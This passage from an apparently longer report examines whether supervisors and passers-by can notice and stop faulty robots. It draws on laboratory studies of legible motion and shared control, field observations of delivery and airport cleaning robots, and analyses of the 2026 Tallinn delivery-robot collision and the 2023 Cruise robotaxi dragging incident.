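People also tended to wait before correcting the robot, which wasted any early clue. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed a larger dataset from this task, with 120 participants and 3,585 corrections. Many people intervened only when the robot had almost finished. Early corrections were so rare, at 6.5% of the data, that the researchers did not analyse them separately.

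They also trained a neural network to predict when a person would step in from seven features of the robot's motion, including Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score. They then removed one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The features that helped mostly measured whether the robot was moving efficiently, directly and steadily towards the correct goal, and they did not single out legibility as one of them. People seem to have responded to motion that looked wrong for the task, which is slightly different from working out where the robot was going.

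### Eyes that show the next target

A clearer signal helped people stop a robot's mistakes sooner in *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025). The robot had a screen for a face, and each pupil displayed a live mirror image of the object the robot was attending to. Thirty-three people told the robot to put a bottle or can on a red or white plate and said "stop" if it did something else. In two of every three trials, the researchers made the robot pick up the wrong object or choose the wrong plate. Each participant used the robot both with the mirror images and with ordinary moving eyes. The researchers did not explain the eyes to them.

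People stopped faults after an average of 9.47 seconds with the mirror images and 10.32 seconds without them. The time saved was similar for early mistakes (4.66 seconds with the images, 5.52 without) and late ones (14.58 and 15.76). An extra 0.85 seconds would be valuable to the woman with the dog, who has about two seconds at the kerb.

The gain could have been much larger, because the eyes turned to the wrong plate well before the arm did. A few people stopped the robot about ten seconds earlier than people usually did with ordinary eyes. Most seemed to notice the wrong plate in the pupils but waited for the arm to confirm it. Krüger and colleagues point out that a robot may look at something for several reasons, and that people could see what it was looking at but not why. They expect more early stops once people get used to the eyes. But more early stops could also mean more false alarms,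 and the analysis measured only how quickly people stopped faults, not how often they interrupted correct actions.

### Sharing control with a robot

In shared control, a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot guesses what they want and helps. The person always knows the right goal, because it is their own, and needs to find out whether the robot has guessed it. Liu and colleagues made the arm's assistance reveal its guess. At each moment, their program scores a possible movement by

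log P(movement | goal the robot has guessed) − log P(movement | most easily confused goal)

and weighs this score against progress towards the guessed goal. The probabilities come from a model of how a person would steer towards each goal, so a high score means that the movement makes sense for one object and not for its neighbour.

In the first test, 20 people steered a dot on a screen towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway there, the program paused and asked which target the computer had guessed. With ordinary assistance, people were right 54% of the time, which is about chance. They were right 96% of the time with moderately legible assistance and 99% with highly legible assistance, though some found the most legible version too assertive.

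Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds, as exaggerated paths usually do. Liu and colleagues conclude that people recognised a correct guess and handed over control sooner. That is plausible, because the robot took over completely whenever somebody released the joystick, but they measured effort rather than when people handed over control.

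Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested a robot arm that communicated through a screen or a voice instead of motion. Twenty-five people stacked groceries on shelves and sorted recycling with the arm. In some trials the robot showed or spoke only its best guess, for example by drawing a box around one bottle on the screen. In others it gave all the likely objects with a percentage for each. In a further version, the robot helped without revealing its guess.

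All four kinds of feedback kept the robot's guess in line with the person's goal for more of the time and reduced what the researchers call corrective inputs. Adding the percentages did not reliably improve either measure further, nor did it consistently raise trust. Just over half of the participants liked the detailed screen best for the simple shelving task, but only 16% did for the cluttered recycling task. One participant said they "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" in the recycling task.

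This finding makes it less likely that a delivery robot could effectively show its uncertainty by displaying a percentage next to its arrow. If people sitting at a joystick ignore the numbers when the scene is busy, a pedestrian probably would too. However, the experiment did not test whether the percentages help people catch a robot that is wrong but displays high confidence, which is where they might matter most.

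### Fewer interventions: better judgement or less vigilance

Both shared-control studies treat less intervention as an improvement. It is an improvement when the robot has guessed correctly, because steering a robot that is already going the right way wastes effort. But people also intervene less when they have stopped paying attention.

The number of interventions cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a robot carries out 100 actions, ten of them faulty, and its designers add a display. Two supervisors each intervened 25 times before the change and ten times after it.

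| | Interventions | Faults caught (of 10) | Sound actions interrupted (of 90) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the display | 25 | 9 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Supervisor A, with the display | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Supervisor B, with the display | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1.2 |

Supervisor A has learned to leave the robot alone when it is right, while Supervisor B has become less watchful and now misses most faults. An experimenter can tell them apart only by planting faults and recording both missed and unnecessary corrections, as the Yale researchers did. Recording where people look would also help, because someone who never saw a fault needs a different remedy from someone who saw it and thought it was fine.

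Belsare and colleagues' measure needs particular care because they counted a "correction" each time the robot's guess about the person's goal changed. A robot that made one wrong guess and kept it while the person gave up would score zero corrections. However, the robot's guess also matched the assigned goal more often when people had feedback, so fewer corrections probably did reflect better coordination in this case. The study does not show whether people remained alert.

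People sometimes stop intervening because they have lost patience with a robot. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examined reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory and found 13 interactions in which the robot made more than one error. People physically stepped in to help in nine of them and disengaged in six, for example by looking at a phone or walking away, so they did both in at least two. A researcher who counted only interventions would record a person who had walked away as having no objection to what the robot was doing.

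Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a robot that was confident and wrong, and warn that legible, forceful assistance could make its mistake harder to ignore. Their own control rule shows how. The arm's movement is a mixture:

movement = β · (person's input) + (1 − β) · (robot's choice)

The person's share, β, starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to its guessed goal. Suppose the robot is heading for the wrong box and the person pushes the joystick in the opposite direction at the same speed. The arm backs away from the box at 20% of that speed when β is 0.6, but keeps moving towards it at 60% when β is 0.2. Continued pushing should eventually change the robot's guess and give the person back some control, but until then the person cannot stop the mistake even though they can see it.

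A direct test would be to make the robot guess wrong in, say, one trial in ten, and measure how soon people take back the joystick and how many let the arm finish. If legible motion improves oversight, people should intervene less when the guess is right and sooner when it is wrong.

### What novices notice

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared supervisors with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven people watched, on a live map and through the robot's cameras, as a simulated robot explored four tunnel networks. In each network, the robot got stuck or took a poor route. Participants could help once per network by marking a point for it to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the network it covered.

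The 11 novices relied on plain signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was up against a wall, but they intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. On average, the robot covered no more ground with novices' help than it did alone, but it covered more with help from the other two groups. The statistical tests appear to treat each person's four attempts as independent, so the differences between groups are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

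Novices were also about as confident as the experienced participants (7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8), while the intermediate group rated their confidence at only 4.2. Jiang and colleagues had ratings from only 19 people, but the pattern is a reason not to judge bystanders' corrections by how confident they are.

In one tunnel network, the robot kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few of the 27 participants noticed and corrected this, and the robot did better alone than with help. Anybody can see that something is wrong when a robot has stopped against a wall, but people need to know where a robot should be going to notice that it is driving smoothly to the wrong place.

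Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. That works when the robot detects that it is stuck, but it would not have helped in the network where the robot took the wrong tunnel without detecting a problem.

### Supervisors and passers-by

Even the novices in these experiments knew far more than a passer-by would about what the robot should be doing. The Yale participants knew that a red shape belonged in a red hole, Krüger and colleagues' participants had given the order themselves, and people sharing control with a robot arm were pursuing their own goal. They could all compare the robot's actions with the correct ones. Someone who sees a delivery robot turn into a side street can understand exactly where it is going and still not know whether the turn is a mistake.

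Passers-by can judge some faults without knowing the robot's task. The woman with the dog can see that the robot should not drive in front of a car without knowing the delivery address. Readable intent is most likely to help with dangers like this, which people can recognize from common knowledge. It would help little if the robot were blocking the wrong doorway or taking a parcel to the wrong house.

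The participants had also agreed to watch, and they expected faults. They could intervene with something simple that worked, such as a push or the word "stop", and nobody would blame them for it. Of the five steps of oversight, the experimenters had largely taken care of noticing, acting and the robot's response, and had supplied the standard for judging. Reading the robot's intent was therefore the step most likely to limit performance, yet legible motion produced no measurable improvement at Yale. On a pavement, any of the other steps may fail first, so the benefit could easily be smaller.

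The Yale participants also improved with practice, missing fewer corrections in the second half of their 64 placements than in the first. But a passer-by may see a particular robot make only one or two decisions.

Faults were also far more common in the laboratory than they should be on a street. The good robot at Yale intended to fail in a quarter of its placements. Suppose a delivery robot makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 manoeuvres, and somebody watches all of them. At the two rates at which people interrupted sound actions at Yale, 2.0% and 9.8%, that person would intervene unnecessarily about 20 or 98 times for each real fault. Strangers would probably step in much less often than people paid to do so, but they would also catch fewer faults. If people stopped a company's robots unnecessarily 98 times for each real fault, the company would have a strong reason to make the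 robots harder to stop.

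## What passers-by do around robots in public places

Passers-by, unlike the people in those experiments, have not agreed to watch a robot. Researchers who follow robots through streets and airports seldom see anyone try to correct one, and people mostly get out of the way. *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) quotes a Chicago pedestrian who met a delivery robot with its headlights on: "we instinctively got out of its way".

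### Making way

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024), Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti studied six-wheeled, knee-high delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. Reeves and Cantarutti followed the robots for three days and collected about 12 hours of video, and Pelikan spent a week taking notes in Tallinn, Estonia. *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025) reports about six hours of video for the same fieldwork, probably because two cameras usually recorded the same events.

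People who met a robot changed their own path slightly and carried on far more often than they did anything conspicuous. Pelikan and colleagues call such adjustments "accommodation work". In one recording, two people walking side by side on a narrow pavement moved into single file well before they met a robot, then edged along the kerb between a metal post and the road. The robot braked for a moment and drove on. Among the few people who did something conspicuous, one pressed the button at a crossing for a robot, another grabbed a robot's antenna, and some children blocked a robot to look at it.

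People who work on the street did more. A window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside for a robot, but it slowed down. The cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave it a small kick. Seen alone, the kick would look like abuse, but the video shows that the cleaner had first tried to help. In another recording, a restaurant worker was putting out cones beside an open basement door. The worker pulled a trolley out of the robot's way and waited for it to pass before placing the next cone. This took only about ten seconds, but it delayed a precaution meant to protect everyone else on the pavement.

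Pelikan and colleagues stress that accommodating a robot does not imply accepting it. Accommodating it does not show trust either. The two people on the narrow pavement lined up early, which Reeves and colleagues take as a sign that they expected to have to avoid the robot themselves. If so, they judged the robot quite accurately. But someone can expect a robot to be bad at sharing a pavement and still assume that it will stop for a car, and an observer cannot tell from a sidestep whether they assume this.

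### The halting problem

Making way is harder when people cannot tell what the robot will do next. For their paper *The Halting Problem*, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023). The title refers to a car stopping for no visible reason, so that other road users cannot tell whether it is giving way. Some cars seemed to wait for another car but set off just as the other driver did, which led to a standoff.

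*Driverless cars* (Brown, 2024) reports that the cars in its videos most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. People may be more likely to post videos of eventful drives, so the footage is better evidence of how standoffs develop than of how often they happen.

Brown and colleagues found the same problem in six hours of video they recorded of cleaning robots in an airport. The robots were of two models, one chest-high and the other hip-high. In one episode, a couple and a mother with her child were walking across a hall, close together but not as a group, when a robot came across their path. It stopped directly in front of them, though it would probably have been out of the way before they reached it if it had kept going.

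Both pairs stopped abruptly. For a few seconds, the robot did not move or show any sign that it was going to. The couple then went round one side of it, and the mother and child went round the other. Almost at once the robot started again, heading into the mother and child's new path. The mother pulled the child by the hand, nearly at a run, to get past in time. The robot turned slightly towards them as they went, while the couple stared at it.

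The robot touched nobody and the stop was safe, but it could have had several causes, each of which called for a different response.

| Why a robot might have stopped | What it will do next | What the mother should do |
|---|---|---|
| It is giving way to her | Stay until she has passed | Go |
| Somebody is too close | Start when the space in front is clear | Keep out of its new path |
| The software is working out a new route | Start at any moment | Wait, or keep well clear |
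| It has broken down | Stay where it is | Go round it |

All four look the same from the outside. Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model would not help the mother either, because it covers where a robot might be going but not why it might have stopped.

Waiting helps in some cases. Suppose a robot is giving way in half of its stops, and the other half are pauses that end at a random moment within four seconds. After two seconds without movement, the chance that it is giving way has risen from 50% to 67%, and after four seconds the mother can be sure. But if the robot stopped because she was too close, it will stay still for as long as she does. She then learns nothing by waiting, and if she tests the robot by walking on, she may make it start moving.

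Brown and colleagues do not explain why the robot restarted, but a rule of this kind would fit the timing. In *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023), a wheelchair user interviewed in Pittsburgh described the same rule in delivery robots, which stopped before they reached her and stayed still until she had moved. She rated them 5 out of 5 for safety. The rule works well when a person's next move takes them out of the robot's way, but the mother stepped into its new path.

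Stops can also endanger people walking behind a robot. Reeves and colleagues describe a pedestrian who followed a delivery robot at a steady distance for about 12 seconds. The robot slowed, wandered to the left and then braked so hard that its rear wheels left the ground. The pedestrian stopped just in time, throwing out an arm for balance, and began to step round the robot, but it set off again. Nothing visible on the pavement explained the stop. Pelikan and colleagues saw many such incidents and experienced some themselves. A signal of intent would probably have given little warning, because robots do not plan emergency stops several seconds ahead.

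A car that stops without explanation can block a whole street. Brown's example is a car that halts in front of a fire engine. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that automated vehicles in cities need to interact with people instead of relying on a passive stop whenever they cannot continue. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says that human drivers show their intentions partly by speeding up and slowing down, and that these signals are still difficult for computers to interpret.

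At present, a bystander who sees a robot make many unexplained stops has good reason to ignore the next one. A robot could make its stops clearer by showing a "waiting for you" signal, provided it then stayed still until the person had passed. This would help with coordination and could also help with oversight, because a stop without the signal would be a reason to suspect a fault.

### Freeing stuck robots

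Passers-by sometimes help robots that get stuck. Weinberg and colleagues summarise four days of observations in Tallinn by Dobrosovestnova and colleagues. Heavy snow trapped many delivery robots, and some pedestrians freed them. People on social media called the robots cute, but some also complained that helpers were giving the companies free labour.

Weinberg and colleagues saw similar behaviour during a trial that the city of Pittsburgh ran with the company Kiwibot in 2021. They watched the robots for 25 hours over 16 visits and interviewed eight passers-by. Residents ordered only nine deliveries, so the company sent the robots on about 1,400 simulated ones. People on the pavement could not tell which deliveries were real. They guessed that the robots carried pizza or post, and one builder asked, "Is someone controlling that?" A QR code on top of each robot led to an explanation, but people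 had to stand over a stationary robot to scan it, and the researchers never saw anyone do so.

One woman lifted a robot out of a rut, patted it and walked on. A vacuum tube lay across the pavement elsewhere, and a construction worker raised it so that a robot could drive underneath. Other people left stuck robots alone, including a man who posed his dog in front of one for a photograph. Another woman, who had watched the robot at the vacuum tube turn back repeatedly, said she thought it was stuck but did not intervene.

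In the last weeks of the trial, the robots began displaying requests for help. One fell into a grate, sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME". A woman who was talking on her phone walked over, read the screen and nudged the robot free with her foot. The display changed to "THANK YOU", and she took a picture. Weinberg and colleagues suggest that such messages encourage people to help, but warn that a siren may also keep people away. The evidence is only a handful of incidents, but strangers are plausibly more willing to help when a robot displays a plain request than when it stops without explanation.

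A rescue like this completes all five steps of oversight. The woman noticed the robot, understood its message, agreed that something was wrong and moved it, and the robot then drove on. But the robot had already detected and reported the problem, which it cannot do when its software misses a fault. Helping can also go wrong, because someone who pushes a stationary robot onwards usually does not know why it stopped. If a sensor had failed, the helper could be overriding a sensible precaution.

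### Oversight or unpaid work

Cheon and Shin (2025), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts. In the central business district, people hurried along looking at their phones and often nearly collided with the knee-high robots. In the quieter district, people had more time to stop and look. In both places, people consistently gave way and the robots rarely did. Cheon and Shin describe these findings as partial because the paper is mainly about their method.

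Cheon and Shin's companion paper, *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), draws on more than 120 hours of fieldwork in the same districts, including over 30 short interviews with people who shared the street with the robots. The robots sounded a horn or played the message "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass" when a person blocked the way, but drove silently round dogs, boxes and other robots. In one case, a robot honked repeatedly at somebody handing out leaflets but made a silent detour round a barking dog.

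Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege". The robots could evidently get round some obstacles, but their design relied on people moving out of the way. The spoken message is easy to understand and works, but like a "Walk" sign, it tells people what to do instead of leaving them to judge the situation.

Stepping aside for a robot can reasonably be called work, even though pedestrians do it for one another all day, because two pedestrians usually share the effort and neither makes money from the encounter. Each person loses very little time, but if a robot on a busy street delays 300 people an hour by two seconds each (invented figures), they lose ten minutes between them for every hour it operates. Stepping aside can also shift risk onto other people. In Pittsburgh, a woman stepped into the road to keep her two barking dogs away from a robot, and a cyclist had to swerve round her.

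Stepping aside for a robot is not oversight, whether or not it counts as work. In the airport videos, people could probably tell that a robot was in the wrong place but could do little about it. One robot drove towards a gap in a café queue. People moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, turned its steering wheel one way and then the other, and went round them. Another cleaned back and forth outside busy toilets. It drove between two travellers and their bags, which they had to snatch out of its path, then stopped in front of the toilet door, where the people waiting could only stare at it.

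A robot was cleaning an empty area at a departure gate when a plane arrived, and the robot got stuck among the passengers coming off. The cleaning supervisor took over and drove it away. The passengers could see the problem just as well, but the supervisor had the controls, knew how to use them and was responsible for the robot.

Company employees also followed the Seoul robots, but most passers-by would not have known. The employees wore casual clothes and carried phones and controllers that could change a robot's speed or route. They hid from customers so that the robots would appear to work alone. A pedestrian who saw a robot heading for trouble might therefore have been a few metres from someone who could stop it, but had no way of knowing whom to shout to.

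People who saw the robots every day knew more about them than passers-by did. One building manager had worked out that a young man following a robot meant a test day. Passers-by often called the robots cute and remarked on their eyes, but a security guard said of the same eyes, "They can't see sideways. Corners are the problem." Cheon and Shin did not check whether the guard was right, but people need this kind of knowledge to judge when a robot is likely to fail, and the woman with the dog could not get it from one encounter. Street cleaners, couriers and guards may be better placed than passers-by to catch a robot's mistakes, although in Seoul they mostly used their knowledge to clear its path.

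### Disabled pedestrians

Accommodating a robot can mean stepping aside, which not everyone can do easily. For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users. All 15 worried about losing space on the pavement. Ten described what they might have to do to avoid a robot, such as backing up, changing their route or leaving the pavement. One pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass, and another was not sure they could get back onto the pavement after leaving it.

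A robot that stops and waits in the path of a manual wheelchair may be harder to deal with than one that keeps moving, because turning the wheelchair takes effort and careful steering. Small robots seem less frightening than large ones, but a wheelchair user may not see them in time. When Han and colleagues showed 15 participants a picture of several robots together, 14 reacted negatively.

Most of these answers were reactions to pictures and videos, but real encounters can be dangerous. Han and colleagues recount how a delivery robot stopped on a dropped kerb and blocked a wheelchair user's way off the road. After the woman, a researcher who later co-wrote a study of robots and accessibility, described the incident on Twitter, the company took the robot off the streets for a short time. Some people accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her. This is perhaps the clearest case in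 these studies of a bystander changing what a company did, but the change came only after she had been in danger.

Nine of the 15 participants wanted robots to announce themselves when they turn, change speed or approach somebody. Some suggested adding text and icons because people may not hear an announcement in a crowd, but a screen on a low robot is hard to read. One participant noted that a left-turn icon might not make it clear who should move. Two wanted a robot to show that it had detected a wheelchair, or that it had detected that they moved more slowly than other pedestrians. Participants were asking for signals of intent and perception much like those that designers already propose.

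Several of them also wanted control over the robot, through a button or voice command that would make it leave the pavement, and two wanted a way to contact its operator. If the operator did not respond, the robot should explain how to switch it off and move it. A wheelchair user stuck in the road because a robot is blocking the kerb already knows it is in the wrong place, so a clearer display of its next move would not help her get onto the pavement.

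Field researchers know less about other disabled people. Han and colleagues cite a study by Bhat and Zhao in which people with visual impairments described service robots as "unfamiliar moving obstacles", partly because the robots did not make their intent clear. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw disabled people near the robots in Pittsburgh. Some may have stayed away to avoid the robots, and researchers on the pavement cannot count them.

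### Faults that nobody filmed

None of these studies describes a passer-by catching a dangerous fault. That is weak evidence about whether people could, because a researcher is unlikely to be present when one occurs. If each robot made one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 hours it operated, researchers watching one robot at a time would need to watch for 1,000 hours, on average, to see one.

| Fieldwork | Hours | Chance of seeing at least one dangerous mistake |
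|---|---|---|
| Airport cleaning robots | 6 | 0.6% |
| Delivery robots in England | about 6 | 0.6% |
| Delivery robots in Pittsburgh | 25 | 2.5% |
| Delivery robots in Seoul | 120 | 11% |

In the Pittsburgh trial, Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near-collisions, but the trial's incident log lists one collision with a vehicle and another with a seated café customer. The routes were fairly quiet, and the company kept the robots indoors in heavy rain and snow. Busier paths may be more dangerous. According to Weinberg and colleagues, *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*, a study on a university campus in Arizona, found that many encounters carried a high risk of collision and that pedestrians and cyclists changed course to avoid the robots.

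Video of an odd incident does not show what the robot's software was doing. Reeves and colleagues admit that they could not tell when a remote operator might have taken over, and that they did not know how often the people they filmed had encountered robots before. In Seoul, the employees following the robots may have prevented some faults before anyone else noticed.

None of these studies compared legible robots with illegible ones. The companies had already decided how their robots moved, so nobody knows whether the pedestrian who nearly fell would have been safer behind a robot with clearer motion. *Robots Among Us* reports that people sharing a space with delivery robots are unsure how the robots will move next, but this doesn't show that legible motion would remove that uncertainty. A company could test this by running two versions of its software on the same street on alternate days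 and measuring how often people hesitate, stumble or have to change direction.

That experiment would measure coordination, but measuring oversight would require making a robot misbehave in public. Vroon and colleagues came close in Delft, in the Netherlands, where they remotely controlled a robot and had it ignore the people around it. According to Weinberg and colleagues, people had to move out of its way and generally adapted. But people have little reason to do more than step aside for an inconsiderate robot. They might respond differently if it were heading for a child or a busy road, but researchers could hardly stage that around people who had not agreed to take part.

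## How a bystander can stop or report a robot

When dangerous faults occurred in Tallinn in 2026 and San Francisco in 2023, passers-by close to the robot or driverless car probably had enough information to see that it was doing something wrong. Whether they could have stopped it depends on the last two steps of oversight, acting and getting the machine to respond, and on what the operator has provided for those steps.

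### The means available

| Means | Time before the machine responds | Who can use it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the way | A second or two | Anyone who can get there | The robot drives round the person or does not detect them |
| Stop button | A second or two | Anyone within reach, if the robot has one | The robot is moving away, or the button is only for staff |
| Speaking to a remote operator through the vehicle | Up to 30 seconds for officials in California | Officials, and others if the operator answers | Nobody is listening, or the operator cannot see the problem |
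| Printed phone number | Perhaps a minute | Anyone who can read it and call | The robot has gone by the time somebody answers |
| Police or fire service | Minutes | Anyone can call them | They arrive after the harm, or do not know whom to contact |

Apart from the Californian limit, these times are rough estimates.

A bystander can often stop a robot by standing in its way, because robots stop for obstacles. A delivery robot travelling at 6 km/h and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs about 0.7 metres to stop. A car travelling at 48 km/h needs nearly 13 metres even if it brakes hard and without delay, so stepping in front of a moving car is reckless, even though stepping in front of a delivery robot can be sensible. ERR's *No major incidents with driverless buses in first three days* quotes a Tallinn transport official as saying of an early driverless bus that "if anyone steps in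 front of it, it will stop in any case". This is true only while the sensors work, and a vehicle that has failed to detect one person may well fail to detect another.

A stop button works even if the robot hasn't detected anyone. It can cut power to the motors at once, or make the robot brake before cutting the power, which is safer on a slope. An industrial emergency stop stays engaged until somebody resets it, so the machine cannot restart by itself. The Tallinn bus had a stop button, but it was for a trained escort on board. On a delivery robot, a button would be at about knee height and moving at walking pace. A person would have to catch up with it and bend down, which many wheelchair users and older people could not do.

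Starship Technologies has equipped its delivery robots with microphones and loudspeakers so that staff can talk to people nearby. This helps a bystander only if a staff member is listening and can take control. Even having a person in control does not guarantee safety. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* describes a collision in Tallinn on 23 July involving a taxi that a person was driving from about 15 km away. According to the police, the operator stopped at a red light and then drove on through the junction. Estonian law treats that person as the driver, but a pedestrian beside the taxi could not have made eye contact with the operator.

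Estonia requires each delivery robot to display a clearly legible identification number and the name and phone number of its user (the person or company operating it), according to Sarap's *Eesti idufirma Starship Technologies pakirobot lubati liiklusesse*. Anyone can therefore call the phone number, but it is there for identification. If a caller takes 10 seconds to read and dial it and waits 20 seconds for an answer, a robot moving at 6 km/h will travel 50 metres in that time.

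Robotaxi companies write much of their contact information for officials. Waymo, for example, publishes a guide for police and fire crews that lists a phone line staffed around the clock. A passer-by who finds the number can call it, but the guide gives them no authority over the car.

The police can also put an injured person in touch with a company. In September 2023 a Starship robot reversed abruptly into an employee of Arizona State University, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 813*. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* reports that a Starship employee asked the police for the woman's details so that he could offer her insurance information and promotional codes. Such contact may help with a claim.

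### Tallinn, 26 October 2026

At about six in the evening, a delivery robot that Starship had developed for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets in Tallinn. A city bus braked sharply and hit it. Loštšin (2026) reported in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, that several people were injured and that the robot left before the police arrived.

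Standing passengers fell when the bus driver braked. The municipal transport company, TLT, said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a summary of ERR's coverage. TLT also said the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching.

The robot's destination was not hidden, and anyone who could see the red pedestrian light and the robot entering the road could tell that it was in the wrong place without knowing anything about its delivery. In this respect, it was close to the best case for oversight by bystanders. But a bystander who sees a robot approaching a junction may not know that it will cross, because most robots presumably stop at red lights.

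Bystanders would have had very little time to stop the robot. If it was travelling at 6 km/h and the bus's path began 3 metres beyond the kerb (both figures are assumptions), it would have reached that path 1.8 seconds after leaving the kerb. An attentive person might have become suspicious about 0.4 seconds before it left the kerb, when it passed the last point at which it could have braked comfortably. That would have left about 2.2 seconds to recognise the fault, decide what to do and make the robot respond.

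A person right beside the robot could perhaps have grabbed or blocked it at the kerb. Someone two steps behind would have had to follow it into the path of a bus, and a parcel is not worth that risk. A phone call would have taken too long. Shouting or waving at the driver might help in a similar case, but here the driver had already seen the robot. None of the reports describes a bystander trying to stop it, and people who stood still may have made the right decision.

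The bus driver was the one who intervened, and could control the bus but not the robot. The driver saw the danger and braked hard, and passengers were injured. In hindsight, braking more gently might have injured fewer people but damaged the robot. A driver who sees something low move into the road at dusk or after dark cannot be expected to weigh those outcomes, because it could be a child.

Starship blamed the signal error on the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the traffic signals lined up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said a light sensor had not worked properly. If the software classified the signal as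 green, a display of the robot's intent would have correctly shown that it was about to cross, with no sign of the error. A display of the signal colour it had detected would have revealed the error, but only to a bystander who compared it with the real light within those two seconds.

### What happened after the collision

Accounts of how the robot left the scene conflict. Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, describes footage from the bus in which the collision pushes the robot across the road. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, quotes a TLT official who told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way", and writes that the robot reportedly continued on its delivery route.

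Starship denies that the robot fled. In the version reported by IT之家, the robot stayed for about ten minutes, and then the support team was contacted and moved it off the road. In The Machine Record's version, somebody moved the robot to a safe spot beside the road before it waited for several minutes. In either case, it could have been gone by the time the police came. Each organisation has an interest in its own account, and Starship's rests on telemetry that the company holds. The police could compare the telemetry with the bus footage and any film that passers-by took.

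People at the junction could do more at this stage. Ten minutes is long enough to photograph the robot's identification number, call the phone number on its side and tell the police which way it went. But they could not have told from its movement whether a remote operator was clearing the road or the software had resumed the delivery. A truthful message such as "Operator moving robot, police informed" would have made this clear. Starship has since routed its robots away from the junction while it investigates, which protects people there, but the same combination of lights could occur at another crossing.

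### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The second incident involved a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. One evening, a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but struck and ran over her. The car stopped briefly, then pulled forward to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

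Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. According to their reports, published in January 2024, the car moved again because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

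Bystanders with a clear view could have known within about a second that the car had run somebody over, but they had no way of knowing that it was about to move again. They would reasonably have expected it to stay where it was after hitting a pedestrian, and neither its initial stop nor its position suggested otherwise. The cause was in the software, which they couldn't see from the street.

Once the car moved, bystanders had almost no time to stop it. At its top speed it would have covered 20 feet in 1.8 seconds, and if it accelerated steadily, the dragging lasted about 3.5 seconds. Nobody could have reached a remote operator in that time. Someone standing in front of the car during its brief stop might have kept it there, if its software had detected them. But they would have needed a reason to stand there instead of helping the woman, and they would have risked their life by relying on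 sensors that had just failed. The commissioned reports concern the car and the company, and give no grounds for blaming witnesses.

An external message announcing the pullover several seconds ahead might have helped, but only if the car also responded to people shouting. Cruise's remedy, which did not depend on bystanders, was to recall 950 vehicles in November 2023 and change their software so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. A stopped car may block an ambulance, but after a collision with a person, waiting for a human to check underneath is the safer default.

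Witnesses could still have helped the investigation. Quinn Emanuel found that, at their first meetings with regulators, Cruise's representatives did not say that the car had dragged the woman and instead relied on playing the full video, which officials may not have seen properly because of connection problems. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. A passer-by's film would have been a record that Cruise did not control, and it could have affected whether cars with the same software stayed on the road.

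### Who may give instructions in California

California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the accompanying regulations on 28 April 2026. These rules give outsiders some power over driverless cars, but nearly all of them are officials.

| Action | Who may take it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Speak to a remote operator | Emergency response officials | The company answers within 30 seconds |
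| Order vehicles out of an area | Emergency response officials | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
| Use a manual override, where fitted | First responders | The company provides access and training |
| Issue a notice of noncompliance | Peace officers, such as police | The company may contest the notice |
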